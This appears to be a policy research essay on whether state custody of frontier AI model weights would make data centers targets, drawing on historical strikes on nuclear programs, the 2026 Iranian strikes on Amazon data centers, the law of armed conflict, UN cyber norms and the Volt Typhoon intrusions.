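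On 28 February 2026, about eight months after the June strikes, the United States and Israel went to war with Iran. The timing doesn't show how much the earlier bombing had achieved, because wars have many causes, and any further delay to Iran's program is hard to separate from the damage already done. But the Arms Control Association had warned years before that any country bombing the program should be ready to bomb it again, perhaps several times, unless Iran let inspectors dismantle what was left. The BESA Center's *Israel's Attacks on Nuclear Facilities in Iraq, Syria and Iran* (2025) describes the June campaign as the latest in a series going back 44 years.

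### The attacks on China that never came

In the early 1960s, President Kennedy worried that a nuclear bomb would make China more aggressive. According to Fuhrmann, Kennedy's government considered options including tactical nuclear weapons and sending saboteurs from Taiwan to destroy key plants. In 1963, American diplomats also sounded out the Soviet Union about acting together, without success. In September 1964, President Johnson's senior advisers decided that they would rather let China test a bomb than attack it without provocation. China carried out its first test the following month.

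The Soviet Union came closer to attacking. In March 1969 Soviet and Chinese troops fought over an island in a border river. That August a Soviet diplomat asked an American official how the United States would react if the Soviet Union attacked China's nuclear facilities. The Soviet Union never attacked, but China agreed that autumn to negotiate over the border, so the threat may have got the Soviet Union part of what it wanted.

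### Does fear of retaliation protect strong states?

In 1964 the United States also held back from attacking China, which did not yet have the nuclear weapons that are an obvious explanation for the Soviet decision. Fuhrmann says that American officials thought the military consequences would be too serious. China had a huge army, which had fought the Americans to a stalemate in Korea, and it could have retaliated against Taiwan or in Southeast Asia. Some American officials also doubted that a few Chinese bombs would change the balance of power much. In the formula, L was high and H was uncertain, so we can't tell from this case which of them decided the matter.

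Researchers writing for the Rising Powers Initiative found that a country's risk of attack rises as it gets closer to building a nuclear weapon, then drops sharply once it has one, though not below the risk for countries that never tried. Fear of nuclear retaliation could explain the drop. But the risk might fall even without that fear, because once a country has the bomb, it is too late to prevent it from getting one.

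Fuhrmann and Kreps's finding that the threat of retaliation doesn't deter attacks doesn't necessarily contradict this, because their data covers attacks on countries without nuclear weapons. Israel could expect to survive anything Iraq or Syria did in response to its raids, but China could not be confident of surviving the American response if it bombed the United States.

Nuclear weapons do not always deter attacks on nuclear facilities. Iraq fired missiles at Dimona during the 1991 Gulf War, although Israel was widely believed to have nuclear weapons by then. The missiles missed, and Iraq was already under heavy bombing when it fired them. Fuhrmann describes no peacetime air strike on the nuclear facilities of a country that already had nuclear weapons.

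This record suggests that China is unlikely to bomb an American data center in peacetime, whoever owns it. The other predictors also make an attack seem unlikely. China and the United States last fought each other directly in Korea, and every country in Fuhrmann's survey that was struck before it had nuclear weapons was undemocratic. The pattern among undemocratic countries is weaker evidence than it looks, though, because Egypt and Libya both wanted to attack Israel, a democracy, and may have held back mainly because they lacked the means.

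Superintelligence might be an exception. If it could disable China's nuclear arsenal, as Katzke and Futerman assume for their argument, China's leaders might prefer to act while their threat to retaliate was still credible.

The nuclear record contains no good test of this. The closest parallel may be the missile defense program that President Reagan announced in 1983, which Soviet leaders said would undermine their ability to retaliate. They pursued diplomacy and worked on countermeasures rather than attacking American laboratories. But the system was many years from working, if it could work at all, so the Soviet Union had time to wait. Chinese leaders who expected superintelligence within months might feel they could not wait.

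### Covert attacks on nuclear-armed countries

Nuclear weapons offer much less protection against sabotage. Horschig notes that the United States has allegedly interfered with North Korea's missile tests, and North Korea has had nuclear weapons since 2006. In 2022 a Russian hacking group targeted three American national laboratories, including Lawrence Livermore, which designs nuclear weapons. Horschig counts this as an operation against the American nuclear program, but nobody outside the group knows whether it got in or what it wanted, and it may have been ordinary spying.

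Covert operations are cheaper than a bombing campaign and easier to deny. According to Horschig, states that used them against nuclear programs have not faced significant international repercussions, and the operations are arguably less likely to escalate than open attacks. They can still provoke retaliation. In March 2022 Iran fired ballistic missiles at what it considered an Israeli target in Iraq, in response to a secret Israeli strike on a drone factory a month earlier. A victim that retaliates on suspicion may also blame the wrong country.

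A Chinese government that wanted to slow down American AI would therefore have good reason to prefer sabotage to missiles. Custody could make sabotage harder, but even isolating the network wouldn't fully prevent it. Natanz was not connected to the internet, and Stuxnet still got in, probably on a portable drive or through a contractor's equipment.

### What a delay would be worth in AI

A delay of months meant little in a nuclear program that took a decade or more, but it could matter much more in AI, where the United States and China may be only months apart. Sabotage no more effective than Stuxnet might let China catch up, or keep an American project from reaching a decisive advantage first. Sabotage is therefore more tempting against AI than one would expect from the nuclear record alone.

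On the other hand, an attack on a data center would cost a lab with backups chips and time, but not its model. The heavy water on the Norwegian ferry, by contrast, was lost for good when saboteurs sank it. Even material that fills heavy containers can be hard to destroy if the owner has time to move it, as Iran's missing uranium shows.

The number of targets also matters. Fuhrmann points out that Iraq and Syria each had one main facility whose loss would delay the whole program, and neither country was close to building a weapon. American AI is now spread across many sites, like Iran's nuclear program, but a centralized national project would be more like Iraq's. It would be especially vulnerable during construction, when an attacker could tell what was being built and the researchers had not yet trained a model they could copy elsewhere.

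Osirak is also a warning for the attacker, because an attack meant to prevent an American national project could lead to one. If China sabotaged a private lab and Washington found out, Congress might demand that the government take over the work, pay for more of it and hide it better. Chinese leaders who knew this history would have to weigh a few months of delay against the risk of a larger and more secret American program, although they might accept that risk if they thought those months would be decisive.

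### Whether state ownership made the difference

Governments have run almost all nuclear weapons programs, so there are too few private ones to compare how often each kind is attacked. But state ownership alone has not been enough to provoke an attack. Britain, France and Australia all built or considered building nuclear weapons, and no country bombed them. Algeria may have wanted nuclear weapons and had poor relations with Israel, but Fuhrmann thinks Israel left it alone partly because the two countries had never fought a major war.

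Private or civilian status didn't protect these targets either. Saboteurs hit a Norwegian fertilizer company, a French warehouse and an Italian engineering firm. Iraq bombed the plant at Bushehr while a West German company was building it to produce electricity, and Israel bombed Osirak while it was under international inspection. The private firms all worked for or were controlled by a government the attacker feared, so these cases can't show what would happen to a company with no such ties. But a frontier lab that supplies the National Security Agency already has such ties.

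Leaders' statements give rivals evidence of a government's intentions, and custody of model weights may do so too. In 1975, long before Iraq's Osirak reactor was finished, Saddam Hussein publicly called buying it the first step toward an Arab atomic weapon. Israeli Prime Minister Menachem Begin gave that hostility more weight than the safeguard provided by French technicians and inspectors. Chinese leaders may also judge an American data center by what American officials say they want from it. A president could threaten to dominate China with AI without taking custody of any weights.

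## The law of targeting and the 2026 strikes on commercial data centers

The nuclear cases include few privately owned targets, but the 2026 war with Iran added several. On 1 March Iranian drones hit two data centers in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) belonging to Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud computing business, and damaged a third in Bahrain. The claim that state custody would turn model weights into a military target assumes that a data center is safer in private hands. The law only partly supports that assumption, because whether a building is a lawful target depends much more on what happens inside it than on who owns it.

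### What counts as a military objective

The law of armed conflict allows attacks on military objectives but not on civilian objects. Article 52(2) of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, sets a two-part test for military objectives. The object must make an effective contribution to military action by its "nature, location, purpose or use", and destroying, capturing or disabling it must offer the attacker a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. Iran, Israel and the United States never joined the protocol, but customary law holds them to the same test, as Klaudia Klonowska and Michael Schmitt explain in *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers*, published by Just Security. These rules apply only during an armed conflict and bind the aggressor and the victim equally.

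In the Lieber Institute's *Dual-Purpose Objects* (2026), Ronald Alcala and Hitoshi Nasu of the US Military Academy write that a data center's building, cooling and backup power usually aren't military objectives by nature, the way a tank is, unless they are an integral part of military infrastructure. They think location matters mainly if the center stands somewhere that already has military significance, such as a base. Most cases therefore depend on use, meaning what the center does now, or purpose, meaning what the enemy will do with it later. A center that processes military intelligence or runs AI for identifying targets is a military objective by use.

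Purpose is harder to judge. Klonowska and Schmitt say that a company's contract with the military isn't enough, because the particular building must serve the armed forces or be almost certain to do so. Alcala and Nasu think such a contract can be sufficient evidence of future military use. They would also take into account exceptionally powerful computers that an army could use but isn't yet using. Mark Lattimer points out in the Lieber Institute's *Dual-Use Objects and Dual-Purpose Attacks* (2026) that the Pentagon's own manual goes further and includes "intended or possible use in the future". An enemy that adopted this wording could argue that nearly any large AI data center in the United States contributes to military action.

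An attacker would still have to show a definite military advantage, and lawyers disagree about whether destroying data that has a backup provides one. Alcala and Nasu say that destroying one server may not give enough advantage if the same information is stored elsewhere. Klonowska and Schmitt think it usually does, though the advantage may be small. *Clouds of war* (2026), from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), would leave backups out of the assessment altogether. The disagreement matters for model weights because they are much easier to replace than the chips that run them. On Alcala and Nasu's reading, a government vault holding a spare copy could remain a civilian object while the machines running the model for the armed forces became a target.

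### Counting the civilian harm

The law limits attacks even on military objectives. The rule of proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. The rule on precautions requires the attacker to do everything feasible to check the target and reduce harm to civilians.

The law has no category for "dual-use" data centers, meaning those that serve both soldiers and civilians. The prevailing view is that once part of a building qualifies as a military objective, the entire building does. Suppose a data center has 100 racks of servers and five of them run a model for the armed forces. In the American and Israeli view, an attacker who can't hit the five separately may ignore the loss of the other 95. The International Committee of the Red Cross would require the attacker to count that loss. Israel applied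 its view to a media building in Gaza that it bombed in 2021, arguing that Hamas's use of part of the building made all of it a military objective. China could cite the Pentagon's position if it bombed an American data center.

Under both views, the attacker must count expected deaths and injuries, including those of the center's staff, and damage to other buildings. The attacker must also count foreseeable physical harm from lost services, such as deaths in a hospital that can no longer reach its records. Inconvenience, such as a day without food-delivery apps, doesn't count. An attacker may struggle to predict these effects because cloud companies don't publish which customers use which buildings.

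The duty to take precautions can favor sabotage over bombing. If hackers could cut off the military's access to a model without harming the center's other customers, the attacker would, on the Red Cross view, have to consider that option first. A government looking for a lawful way to disable an AI system would then lean toward sabotage, as would one trying to avoid retaliation.

The defending state must also do what it feasibly can to keep civilians away from its military objectives. Moffet and Travers, in *AWS in the Cross-Hairs*, compare putting military computing in a shared data center to putting a munitions factory in a residential area. South Korea keeps sensitive defense documents in a dedicated military data center, and when North Korea attacked the center in 2017, civilian services were unaffected.

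Following this advice could make state-held weights easier to attack lawfully. Moving a military model from a shared cloud to a dedicated government site would spare banks and hospitals in a war, but the enemy would have less doubt about what the site was for and less civilian harm to weigh against destroying it.

### Three kinds of site

A commercial data center that does no military work is a civilian object, even if it once trained a model that soldiers now use. The Intercept gives the example of an $11 billion Amazon site in Indiana, whose 500,000 chips helped build Anthropic's model Claude. Ioannis Kalpouzos, a visiting professor at Harvard Law School, told The Intercept that the site's past work wouldn't make it a target, but that it could become one if it were currently being used to improve a model for use in military operations.

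An attacker unsure whether an object is civilian must generally presume that it is. That presumption protects a commercial data center in principle, but outsiders can hardly check what the center does, and cloud work can move from one building to another. Hickey, Glick and colleagues (2026), in *In the Line of Fire*, advise technology companies to publicize the civilian nature of their facilities. An enemy has little reason to believe such a statement from a company that also has secret military contracts.

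A data center that runs a model for the armed forces can become a military objective in wartime if the work contributes to operations, even if a private company owns the center. Microsoft reserves part of its cloud for the Pentagon and runs that part from data centers in Des Moines, Iowa, and Northern Virginia. Kalpouzos said that a center supporting the Pentagon's joint cloud program would be targetable. The company servers that run Mythos might also be military objectives during the war with Iran if the National Security Agency used them to find weak points in Iranian infrastructure for military operations.

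A government facility that holds a model's weights is the least settled of these cases. Custody isn't one of the four criteria, so its status depends on what the government does with the model. A Commerce Department office that only tests models for safety would have a strong claim to civilian status. If the Defense Department kept a copy ready for planning operations, the site could qualify as a military objective by purpose, even before anyone used the model.

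Whether a data center belongs to a civilian or military agency is evidence of how it is used, but doesn't decide whether it is a military objective. Los Alamos designs nuclear weapons, although it belongs to the Energy Department, a civilian agency. Alcala and Nasu cite the nuclear simulations on El Capitan, a supercomputer at Lawrence Livermore, as an example of computing that could make a machine a military objective. Klonowska and Schmitt say that a data center that held only personnel records on the Army Corps of Engineers' park rangers wouldn't contribute effectively to military action, although the Corps is part of the Army.

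In practice, an officer choosing targets might not look so closely. RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure* states flatly that a data center owned or operated by a military is a lawful target. Civilian custody would probably protect a site better than Pentagon custody, but only while the civilian agency kept military work out of the building.

### The strikes in the Gulf

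In the first 24 hours of the war, American forces reportedly used AI to help identify and prioritize about 1,000 targets in Iran (Buzatu, 2026, *Bombing Clouds*). Iranian drones reached the Amazon sites the next day. Amazon said two facilities in the UAE were "directly struck" and a drone strike nearby damaged a third in Bahrain (w.media, *Three Amazon facilities impacted by drone strikes amidst war*). The strikes damaged buildings and cut power, and the water used to fight the fires caused further damage.

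Amazon divides each cloud region into availability zones, separate groups of data centers meant to keep working if another zone fails. The attacks badly impaired two of the three zones in the UAE and one in Bahrain, according to *The Legal and Policy Fallout from Data Center Strikes* (Abuwasel, 2026). Banking, payment and delivery services failed across the region. Amazon urged customers to move their work elsewhere, and its UAE centers were still not working normally on 11 March.

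Iran's Fars News Agency said Iran had hit the Bahrain facility on purpose, to find out what part such centers played in helping the enemy's armed forces and spies. Amazon's account leaves open whether the drone missed the data center or was aimed at something else. Hickey and colleagues report that Iran also claimed the American military had used the Amazon sites for intelligence analysis and war simulations.

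Much of this claim is plausible for Amazon's cloud as a whole. *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn, 2026) cites reports that during the war American forces used Claude, which runs on Amazon's cloud, to assess intelligence, identify targets and simulate battles. Iran could have read the same reports. But nobody has publicly shown that the three damaged buildings hosted any of this work, and Amazon declined to comment on the claim.

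Known American practice offers mixed evidence about whether the military used the Gulf data centers. Pentagon rules generally require cloud contractors to keep government data in the United States or on Defense Department premises, unless an official authorizes an exception. But armed forces prefer to run urgent AI tasks close to the fighting because distance causes delay. Klonowska and Schmitt therefore think any military use of the Gulf sites was more likely to involve running AI than storing data. RUSI considers it highly unlikely that Iran knew whether American or Israeli forces used the sites.

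### The list of 18 companies and the later claims

On 11 March an Iranian news agency published a list of dozens of sites in the region that it called "enemy technology infrastructure", including Microsoft and Google data centers. On 31 March the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, the force behind the drone strikes, threatened 18 companies. Twelve were American technology companies, according to bne IntelliNews' *IRGC threatens to strike US tech companies in retaliation for assassinations*: Apple, Cisco, Dell, Google, HP, IBM, Intel, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, Oracle and Palantir. The other six were Boeing, GE, JP Morgan, Tesla and two Emirati firms, G42 and Spire Solution, though Quartz called all 18 American.

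The Guards said American technology and AI companies were central to tracking people for assassination, and threatened to hit a company's facility for every further assassination in Iran. They told employees to leave their workplaces and residents within a kilometer to evacuate. The list did not include Amazon or Anthropic, whose model had reportedly helped with targeting.

Amazon was nevertheless the next company hit. On 1 April Iran struck one of its facilities in Bahrain, temporarily disrupting services, and the country's interior ministry confirmed a fire, according to News On AIR's *Iran strikes Amazon Web Services facility in Bahrain* (2026). The Guards claimed to have destroyed the center. They also claimed to have struck an Oracle data center in Dubai, according to bne IntelliNews' *IRGC claims strikes on Oracle and Amazon data centres* (2026), but the Dubai government called that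 claim "fake news" (Ata and Hilotin, in *Dubai denies reports of an IRGC 'attack' on an Oracle data centre*).

In July the Guards said they had destroyed the heart of Amazon's data center in Bahrain with missiles. w.media's *Iran targets Amazon Web Services data center in Bahrain* (2026) found no confirmation on Amazon's public status page. This time the Guards said they were retaliating for American strikes on an unfinished nuclear power plant. Even if the American strikes were illegal, they couldn't make Amazon's building a military objective, since the test depends on what the building contributes to military action.

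### The strikes in Tehran

American and Israeli forces reportedly bombed at least two data centers in Tehran on 5 March. SMEX, a digital rights organization, cites reports that one of them had links to the Revolutionary Guards. On 11 March a missile, apparently American or Israeli, destroyed a digital security center at the state-run Bank Sepah. The bank was processing military salaries at the time, according to Iran International's *Missile hit Sepah Bank digital security center in Tehran* (2026). Paying soldiers is much less closely tied to military operations than helping them find targets, and civilians also used the bank.

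The strike most relevant to state custody hit Sharif University of Technology, a public university in Tehran, on 6 April. It damaged a data center that supported Iran's AI platform, according to The New Arab's *Iran top university struck as US-Israeli war cripples healthcare system* (2026). Israel had said it would attack alleged military infrastructure in universities. A professor at the site called Sharif "a purely academic institution" in Arab Times' *Airstrike Hits Tehran’s Sharif University, Disrupts Online Systems* (2026), but Times Higher Education's *As Iran shows, dual-use research risks making campuses military targets* describes a dangerous blurring of civilian and military research there.

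Sharif is perhaps the closest real case of an attack on a state's AI computing. But nobody has shown that the attackers chose it because of the AI platform, and Iran's science minister said more than 30 institutions took direct hits during the war. The case is therefore weak evidence of whether a rival would attack a government model to stop it from improving.

### Were the attacks legal?

Moffet and Travers conclude that Iran's strikes on the Amazon sites were probably war crimes. They saw no public evidence of military use, and they think that bombing a shared data center could be indiscriminate even if armed forces used it, because a bomb can't hit only the military servers. They say there is too little information to judge the American and Israeli strikes in Tehran, though these too risked being unlawful.

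Klonowska and Schmitt are more cautious about the Gulf. If the Amazon centers had no present or almost certain future military role, the strikes were illegal. If they had one, the strikes' legality depends on what Iran knew and what harm it expected, neither of which is public. The lack of evidence of military work doesn't prove there was none, since armed forces would be unlikely to disclose it. But Iran's own explanation counts against Iran, because an attacker must identify a building's role before bombing it and can't lawfully bomb it to find out.

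SMEX goes further and argues that data centers should not be lawful targets at all. That would protect civilians better, but it would also require a country at war to spare commercial data centers that its enemy's armed forces depend on. Recent practice has mostly moved away from such protection. Hathaway, Khan and Revkin argue that attacks on dual-use objects have blurred the line between civilian and military targets in recent decades, and that the United States has played a critical part in this since the 1991 Gulf War. The United States would have trouble persuading a wartime enemy to treat data centers shared by American civilians and armed forces more generously than it has treated other countries' infrastructure.

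### What private ownership was worth

Private ownership did not protect Amazon's data centers. Iran claimed that they helped the enemy and attacked them without showing that they did. State custody of a model was not a precondition for the attack. Legal uncertainty did not protect the sites either, although under the law doubt should count in a building's favor. A frontier lab that works for the American military should therefore expect a wartime enemy to consider its data centers possible targets, even if the lab keeps custody of its own weights.

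The strikes are much weaker evidence about an attack in peacetime. American and Israeli forces were already bombing Iran, so hitting Amazon's data centers probably added little to the retaliation Iran could expect. A peacetime attack by China would risk starting a war. The Amazon sites were also within reach of Iranian drones and outside the United States, unlike Los Alamos or a data center in Iowa.

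RUSI suggests that Iran wanted to damage the Gulf states' reputation as a safe place for investment, disrupt daily life and warn anyone who supported American forces. Large American buildings full of expensive equipment suited those aims whether or not they ran frontier AI, and Iran doesn't seem to have been trying to stop the development of a particular model. The buildings were also easy to disable, because fences don't stop drones and wrecking a data center's exposed cooling equipment can shut it down even if the servers are untouched.

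State custody could make some copies of a model safer from attack. A company that serves its best model from the Gulf to cut delays must put the weights there, whereas a government would be more likely to keep its copy at a guarded site at home. UNIDIR warns that a country at war may feel compelled to strike computing facilities in neutral states if its enemy depends on them. For a model that armed forces use, the location of the servers could affect the risk of attack more than whether a company or the state controls them.

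## Peacetime norms and Chinese footholds in American infrastructure

Iran hit Amazon's data centers during a war, but the United States and China are at peace, and the rules for what their hackers may do to each other are much looser than the wartime law of targeting. States have promised not to damage infrastructure that people in other countries depend on, but the promise is voluntary and doesn't cover spying. Chinese hackers have spent years inside American power, water and telecommunications networks, many of which are privately owned. These intrusions are some of the best evidence of how China treats civilian systems that would matter in a war.

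### The United Nations norm

In June 2015, experts from 20 countries, including China, Russia and the United States, agreed on principles for how states should behave online. One principle in the United Nations' *Report of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2015) is that states should not conduct or knowingly support hacking that "intentionally damages critical infrastructure" or otherwise impairs its use "to provide services to the public". The United States had wanted this norm, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The 2015 GGE Report*. The General Assembly then called on all member states to be guided by the experts' report, according to the ICT4Peace Foundation's *Critical Infrastructure and Offensive Cyber Operations* (2019).

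The norm is not binding. The experts wrote that their norms don't seek to prohibit anything international law otherwise allows, and this one covers only activity "contrary to its obligations under international law". A government that considers its hacking lawful can therefore claim to be following the norm. The experts hoped that norms would at least set expectations against which other states could judge a government's conduct.

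Ten years of further talks haven't made the promise binding. A second group of experts reaffirmed and explained it in 2021. In July 2025, 193 states ended five years of negotiations by setting up a permanent forum and approving a report that they had significantly watered down, according to RUSI's *The Rules of the Road in Cyberspace, 10 Years Later*. That report, the United Nations' *Final report of the open-ended working group* (2025), still describes all 11 norms as voluntary. Western states wanted to focus on carrying out the existing norms, while another group wanted to keep writing new ones, according to Digital Watch's *UN OEWG concludes, paving way for permanent cybersecurity mechanism*.

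The infrastructure norm forbids only damage and disruption, so it doesn't cover a spy who copies files or a hacker who breaks into a water utility, takes the administrator's password and waits. Security officials call the hacker's tactic pre-positioning, which means gaining hidden access to a network in peacetime to disrupt it later. Copying a model's weights therefore doesn't break the norm, whether the thief takes them from a company or from the state.

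### Does an AI data center count?

The United Nations explained in 2021 that each state decides which of its infrastructure is critical. Its examples included energy, water, health care, finance, telecommunications and elections. States could designate other kinds, and leaving something off the list didn't make it acceptable to target. Data centers and cloud services weren't among the examples, but the 2025 report names both as increasingly vulnerable to malicious activity.

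The United States defines critical infrastructure broadly. Just Security counts 16 sectors, including communications and the defense industrial base. Washington could add frontier AI data centers to the list without taking custody of any weights.

Other states might still dispute that every such center provides "services to the public". A cloud data center that hosts hospital records clearly does, but the case is harder to make for a center that only trains an unreleased model. If Chinese hackers ruined the training run, the lab would lose months of work, but no patient or customer would lose a service. The United States could answer that the norm also forbids intentional damage, and that the words about public services apply only to other kinds of interference, though the text allows either reading.

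Military or intelligence control would weaken the American claim. The norm has no exception for military sites and doesn't mention ownership. But a center that runs a model only for the NSA or for weapons scientists doesn't serve the public in any ordinary sense, and none of the sectors listed in 2021 is military. If China disrupted such a center, it could say it had attacked a military system and left civilians alone. The American claim would be stronger for a shared center that also served banks and hospitals, or for a civilian agency's safety-testing site.

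A data center could therefore lose some of this protection under state custody, but only if the government used the center for military or intelligence work. A company that did the same work on its own servers would run the same risk. The loss would also be modest, because the norm is voluntary and applies only to hacking. The United Nations Charter separately bans the use of force, including bombing a data center in peacetime, no matter who owns it.

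### Sovereignty and government functions

Another part of peacetime law could favor state custody. The Tallinn Manual 2.0 (2017) is an influential but nonbinding guide to how existing international law applies to hacking. Legal experts wrote it at the invitation of the CCDCOE, a cyber defense center in Estonia that works with NATO.

The experts thought a hacking operation could violate a country's sovereignty in two ways. It could infringe on the country's territory, for example by damaging equipment or disabling computers. Or it could interfere with "inherently governmental functions", the jobs that only a state does, such as running elections, collecting taxes and carrying out key defense activities.

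An operation can interfere with a government function without breaking anything. Suppose hackers secretly altered a model so that it overlooked certain software flaws. If a company used the model to check its own products, lawyers could argue about whether the hackers had damaged anything. The United States could more easily call the operation illegal if the Defense Department relied on the model to protect its networks, because the hackers would then have interfered with national defense.

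Some governments have adopted similar tests, according to positions collected by the CCDCOE. The Czech Republic says hacking violates sovereignty if it interferes with data or services essential to a government function and significantly disrupts that function. But it also counts disruption of any infrastructure if the effect on national security or the economy is significant, so a serious attack on a private lab might qualify too. Another government says sovereignty covers computer infrastructure "irrespective of whether it is governmental or private".

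State custody therefore offers only a narrow advantage, because the protection depends on what the government does with the model. A company's server might get the same protection while running the model for the armed forces, and an unused copy in a government vault might get very little.

Some state property has stronger protection. Under the Tallinn Manual, any interference with computers aboard a ship or aircraft that has sovereign immunity, such as a warship, violates sovereignty wherever the ship or aircraft is. This rule would give more protection to a model on a Navy destroyer in a foreign port than to one in New Mexico. A data center on American soil is covered only by the ordinary rules about territory and government functions.

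If sabotage did violate sovereignty, the United States could legally respond with countermeasures, which are otherwise unlawful acts that a victim may use to make the other state stop. Custody could therefore give the United States more freedom to hack back. The gain is probably small, though, because the country could already impose sanctions and expel diplomats without that justification.

### The law on spying

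These rules do much less against theft. The Tallinn experts, quoted in the CCDCOE's *Peacetime cyber espionage*, concluded that peacetime cyber espionage "does not per se violate international law", although the method might. They sometimes disagreed about particular methods, according to The Cipher Brief. Most didn't think that planting malicious code in another country's computers and leaving it there was illegal in itself, unless the computers lost some function. On that view, a Chinese spy could copy the weights from a government network and leave a way back in without violating American sovereignty.

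International law protects private companies from espionage no better than it protects governments. The experts saw no legal difference between stealing commercial secrets and other spying, and the CCDCOE points out that the 2015 United Nations norms don't mention economic espionage. It is also unclear whether a company could sue a foreign state that stole from it. Obama and Xi promised that year not to steal secrets for commercial advantage, but this was a political commitment that went beyond what the law required. A thief therefore has little reason under international law to prefer a company's copy of the weights to the government's.

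States also disagree about whether sovereignty is a rule that a cyber operation can break. Kułaga (2024), in *Mapping the Position of States on the Application of Sovereignty in Cyberspace*, sorts their positions into three models, which treat sovereignty as an international authority, only a principle, or more than a principle. If it is only a principle, an operation is illegal only when it breaks another rule, such as the bans on using force and on coercing another state. According to HaystackID, a later handbook from the University of Exeter and the CCDCOE found that the disagreement persisted.

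The United States has been careful to preserve its own legal freedom to operate in foreign networks. In a statement quoted by the CCDCOE, it says that remote operations on another country's computers aren't automatically illegal, most clearly when they have little or no effect. Defense Department lawyers have also compared proposed military operations with intelligence work, which international law doesn't generally forbid. The United States would therefore have trouble accusing China of breaking international law merely by copying a file or keeping a foothold in a network.

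### Volt Typhoon

Intrusions by Volt Typhoon, a hacking group that the United States and its allies attribute to the Chinese state, are more alarming than ordinary espionage. *Major Cyber Incident* (Bamber and Shelley, 2026) dates the group's intrusions on Guam and the American mainland to mid-2021. In May 2023 Microsoft judged, with medium confidence, that the group wanted to be able to cut communications between the United States and Asia in a future crisis.

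American agencies went further in February 2024, saying with high confidence that the hackers were preparing to disrupt physical systems. The assessment appeared in *PRC State-Sponsored Actors Compromise and Maintain Persistent Access to U.S. Critical Infrastructure*, which CISA, the federal agency for cyber defense, issued with the NSA, the FBI and allied governments. The agencies had confirmed break-ins mainly in communications, energy, transportation and water. In some networks they saw signs that the hackers had kept their access for at least five years.

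They based this judgment partly on what the hackers did once inside. Volt Typhoon typically got in through a flaw in a router or firewall, collected administrators' passwords, and moved around using software already on the victim's computers, which left little for a virus scanner to find. It then learned how the network worked and returned from time to time for fresh passwords, but it didn't take the sort of files a spy would want. In one case it probably copied the password database from three servers over four years.

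The hackers also tried to move from office computers to the machines that control physical equipment. In one confirmed case they reached a control system and were in a position to reach another. CISA warned that they could use such access to disrupt power and water controls, or the heating and cooling of server rooms. Some victims were small organizations with weak security that served larger ones or important locations. These organizations had few secrets that would justify five years of spying, but shutting them down during a war could be very useful.

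Guam has American air and naval bases that would be important in a war over Taiwan, which is one reason analysts connect the intrusions with such a war. Other evidence comes from a December 2024 meeting in Geneva between Chinese officials and members of the outgoing Biden administration. The Wall Street Journal reported in April 2025 that the Chinese remarks were "indirect and somewhat ambiguous", but that most of the Americans took them as a tacit admission and a warning about Taiwan (quoted in Schneier, 2025, *China Sort of Admits to Being Behind Volt Typhoon*). Taiwan News identifies the speaker as Wang Lei, a senior cyber official, who linked the hacking to American military support for the island but did not say that Beijing was responsible for it.

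This account depends on unnamed American officials' interpretation of vague remarks. If they were right, China was using its footholds to deter the United States, and the discovery of some of them mattered less than before. Dakota Cary, a China researcher at the security company SentinelOne, thought Beijing might have wanted to signal more directly to the incoming Trump administration what a war over Taiwan would involve.

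China publicly denies responsibility for the hacking. The Chinese report *Volt Typhoon* (2024) argued that the hackers had more in common with a ransomware gang, and that American agencies had invented the Chinese connection to get more money from Congress. The American security company ThreatMon accused China's virus response center of misrepresenting the company's research to support such claims, according to The Record's *Chinese cyber agency accused of 'false and baseless' claims*. In the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Spokesperson’s Remarks on Report Revealing Truths of US Hyping up* (2024), Mao Ning accused the United States of planting Chinese text in its hacking tools to frame China, and of pre-positioning access in internet equipment around the world.

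### The American response

The United States has treated Volt Typhoon as worse than spying. American officials had said they would consider hacking civilian infrastructure an unacceptable provocation and perhaps an act of war, according to Taiwan News. But they recognized the Salt Typhoon break-ins at telephone companies as the kind of thing American spies also do.

Their public actions have been much milder than this language. In early 2024 the FBI and the Justice Department disrupted the KV Botnet, a network of hijacked routers that Volt Typhoon used to hide the origin of its attacks. The agencies also published technical advice for the victims. In April 2026 CISA and its foreign partners issued another warning about Volt Typhoon and similar groups, and described their hidden networks as "low-cost, low-risk, deniable", according to Bloomberg Government's *US Cyber Agency Warns About China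 Threats in Compromised Devices* (2026). If there has been any secret retaliation, it hasn't made the hackers stop.

In October 2026 Black Lotus Labs, the research arm of the telecommunications company Lumen, reported that Volt Typhoon had been using another way of hiding since late 2023 and had relied on it more after the American takedown. Kapko (2026) explains in *Researchers uncover Volt Typhoon’s covert, ephemeral network* that the hackers chain together a few hijacked devices, use them for about four hours on average, and then take the chain apart. They can build a new one in under two minutes, so the FBI has no fixed network to seize.

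Black Lotus Labs had warned hundreds of victims, including telecommunications, water, energy and rail organizations, government bodies, defense contractors, universities and IT firms. Citing unnamed sources, DiMolfetta (2026) also reports in *China’s ‘Volt Typhoon’ quietly built another hacking network following US crackdown* that the campaign had affected Energy Department facilities. Los Alamos belongs to that department, but so do many offices and power systems unrelated to AI. Nobody has publicly said that Volt Typhoon reached a classified network.

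China's accusation that the United States does the same is plausible. The New York Times reported in 2019 that American military hackers had planted code in Russia's power grid, though President Trump denied it. The NSA has reportedly used Mythos to look for weak points in Chinese infrastructure, though finding a weakness isn't the same as breaking in. Stuxnet, which may have been partly American, did more physical damage than anyone has traced to Volt Typhoon, although it targeted an enrichment plant rather than a public water supply.

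### Entry without disruption

By April 2025 Volt Typhoon hadn't disrupted any of the systems it had entered, according to Cyber Daily's *China admits to being behind Volt Typhoon cyber activity* (2025). Later accounts also describe hidden access rather than sabotage. China seems to have accepted the risk of breaking into civilian networks, many of them private, because access to them would be useful in a war. So far it hasn't caused the damage that the United Nations norm forbids.

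Neither the norm nor American threats should get much credit for this. A hacker who turns off a city's water reveals the foothold, and the utility will then remove it. If China wants its access for a war over Taiwan, it has good reason to save it until then, even if it fears no punishment. Fear of retaliation probably helps prevent a peacetime blackout, since the United States could hardly ignore one, but we can't tell from the record how much.

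AI could give China a reason to use its footholds before a war. Hackers inside a power company can wait, because their access keeps most of its value as long as they go unnoticed. But access that could ruin a training run is most valuable before the run ends. If Chinese leaders believed that an American project was about to gain a decisive advantage, they might do best to use their access in peacetime. China's restraint toward water utilities is therefore weak evidence that it would show the same restraint toward an AI lab.

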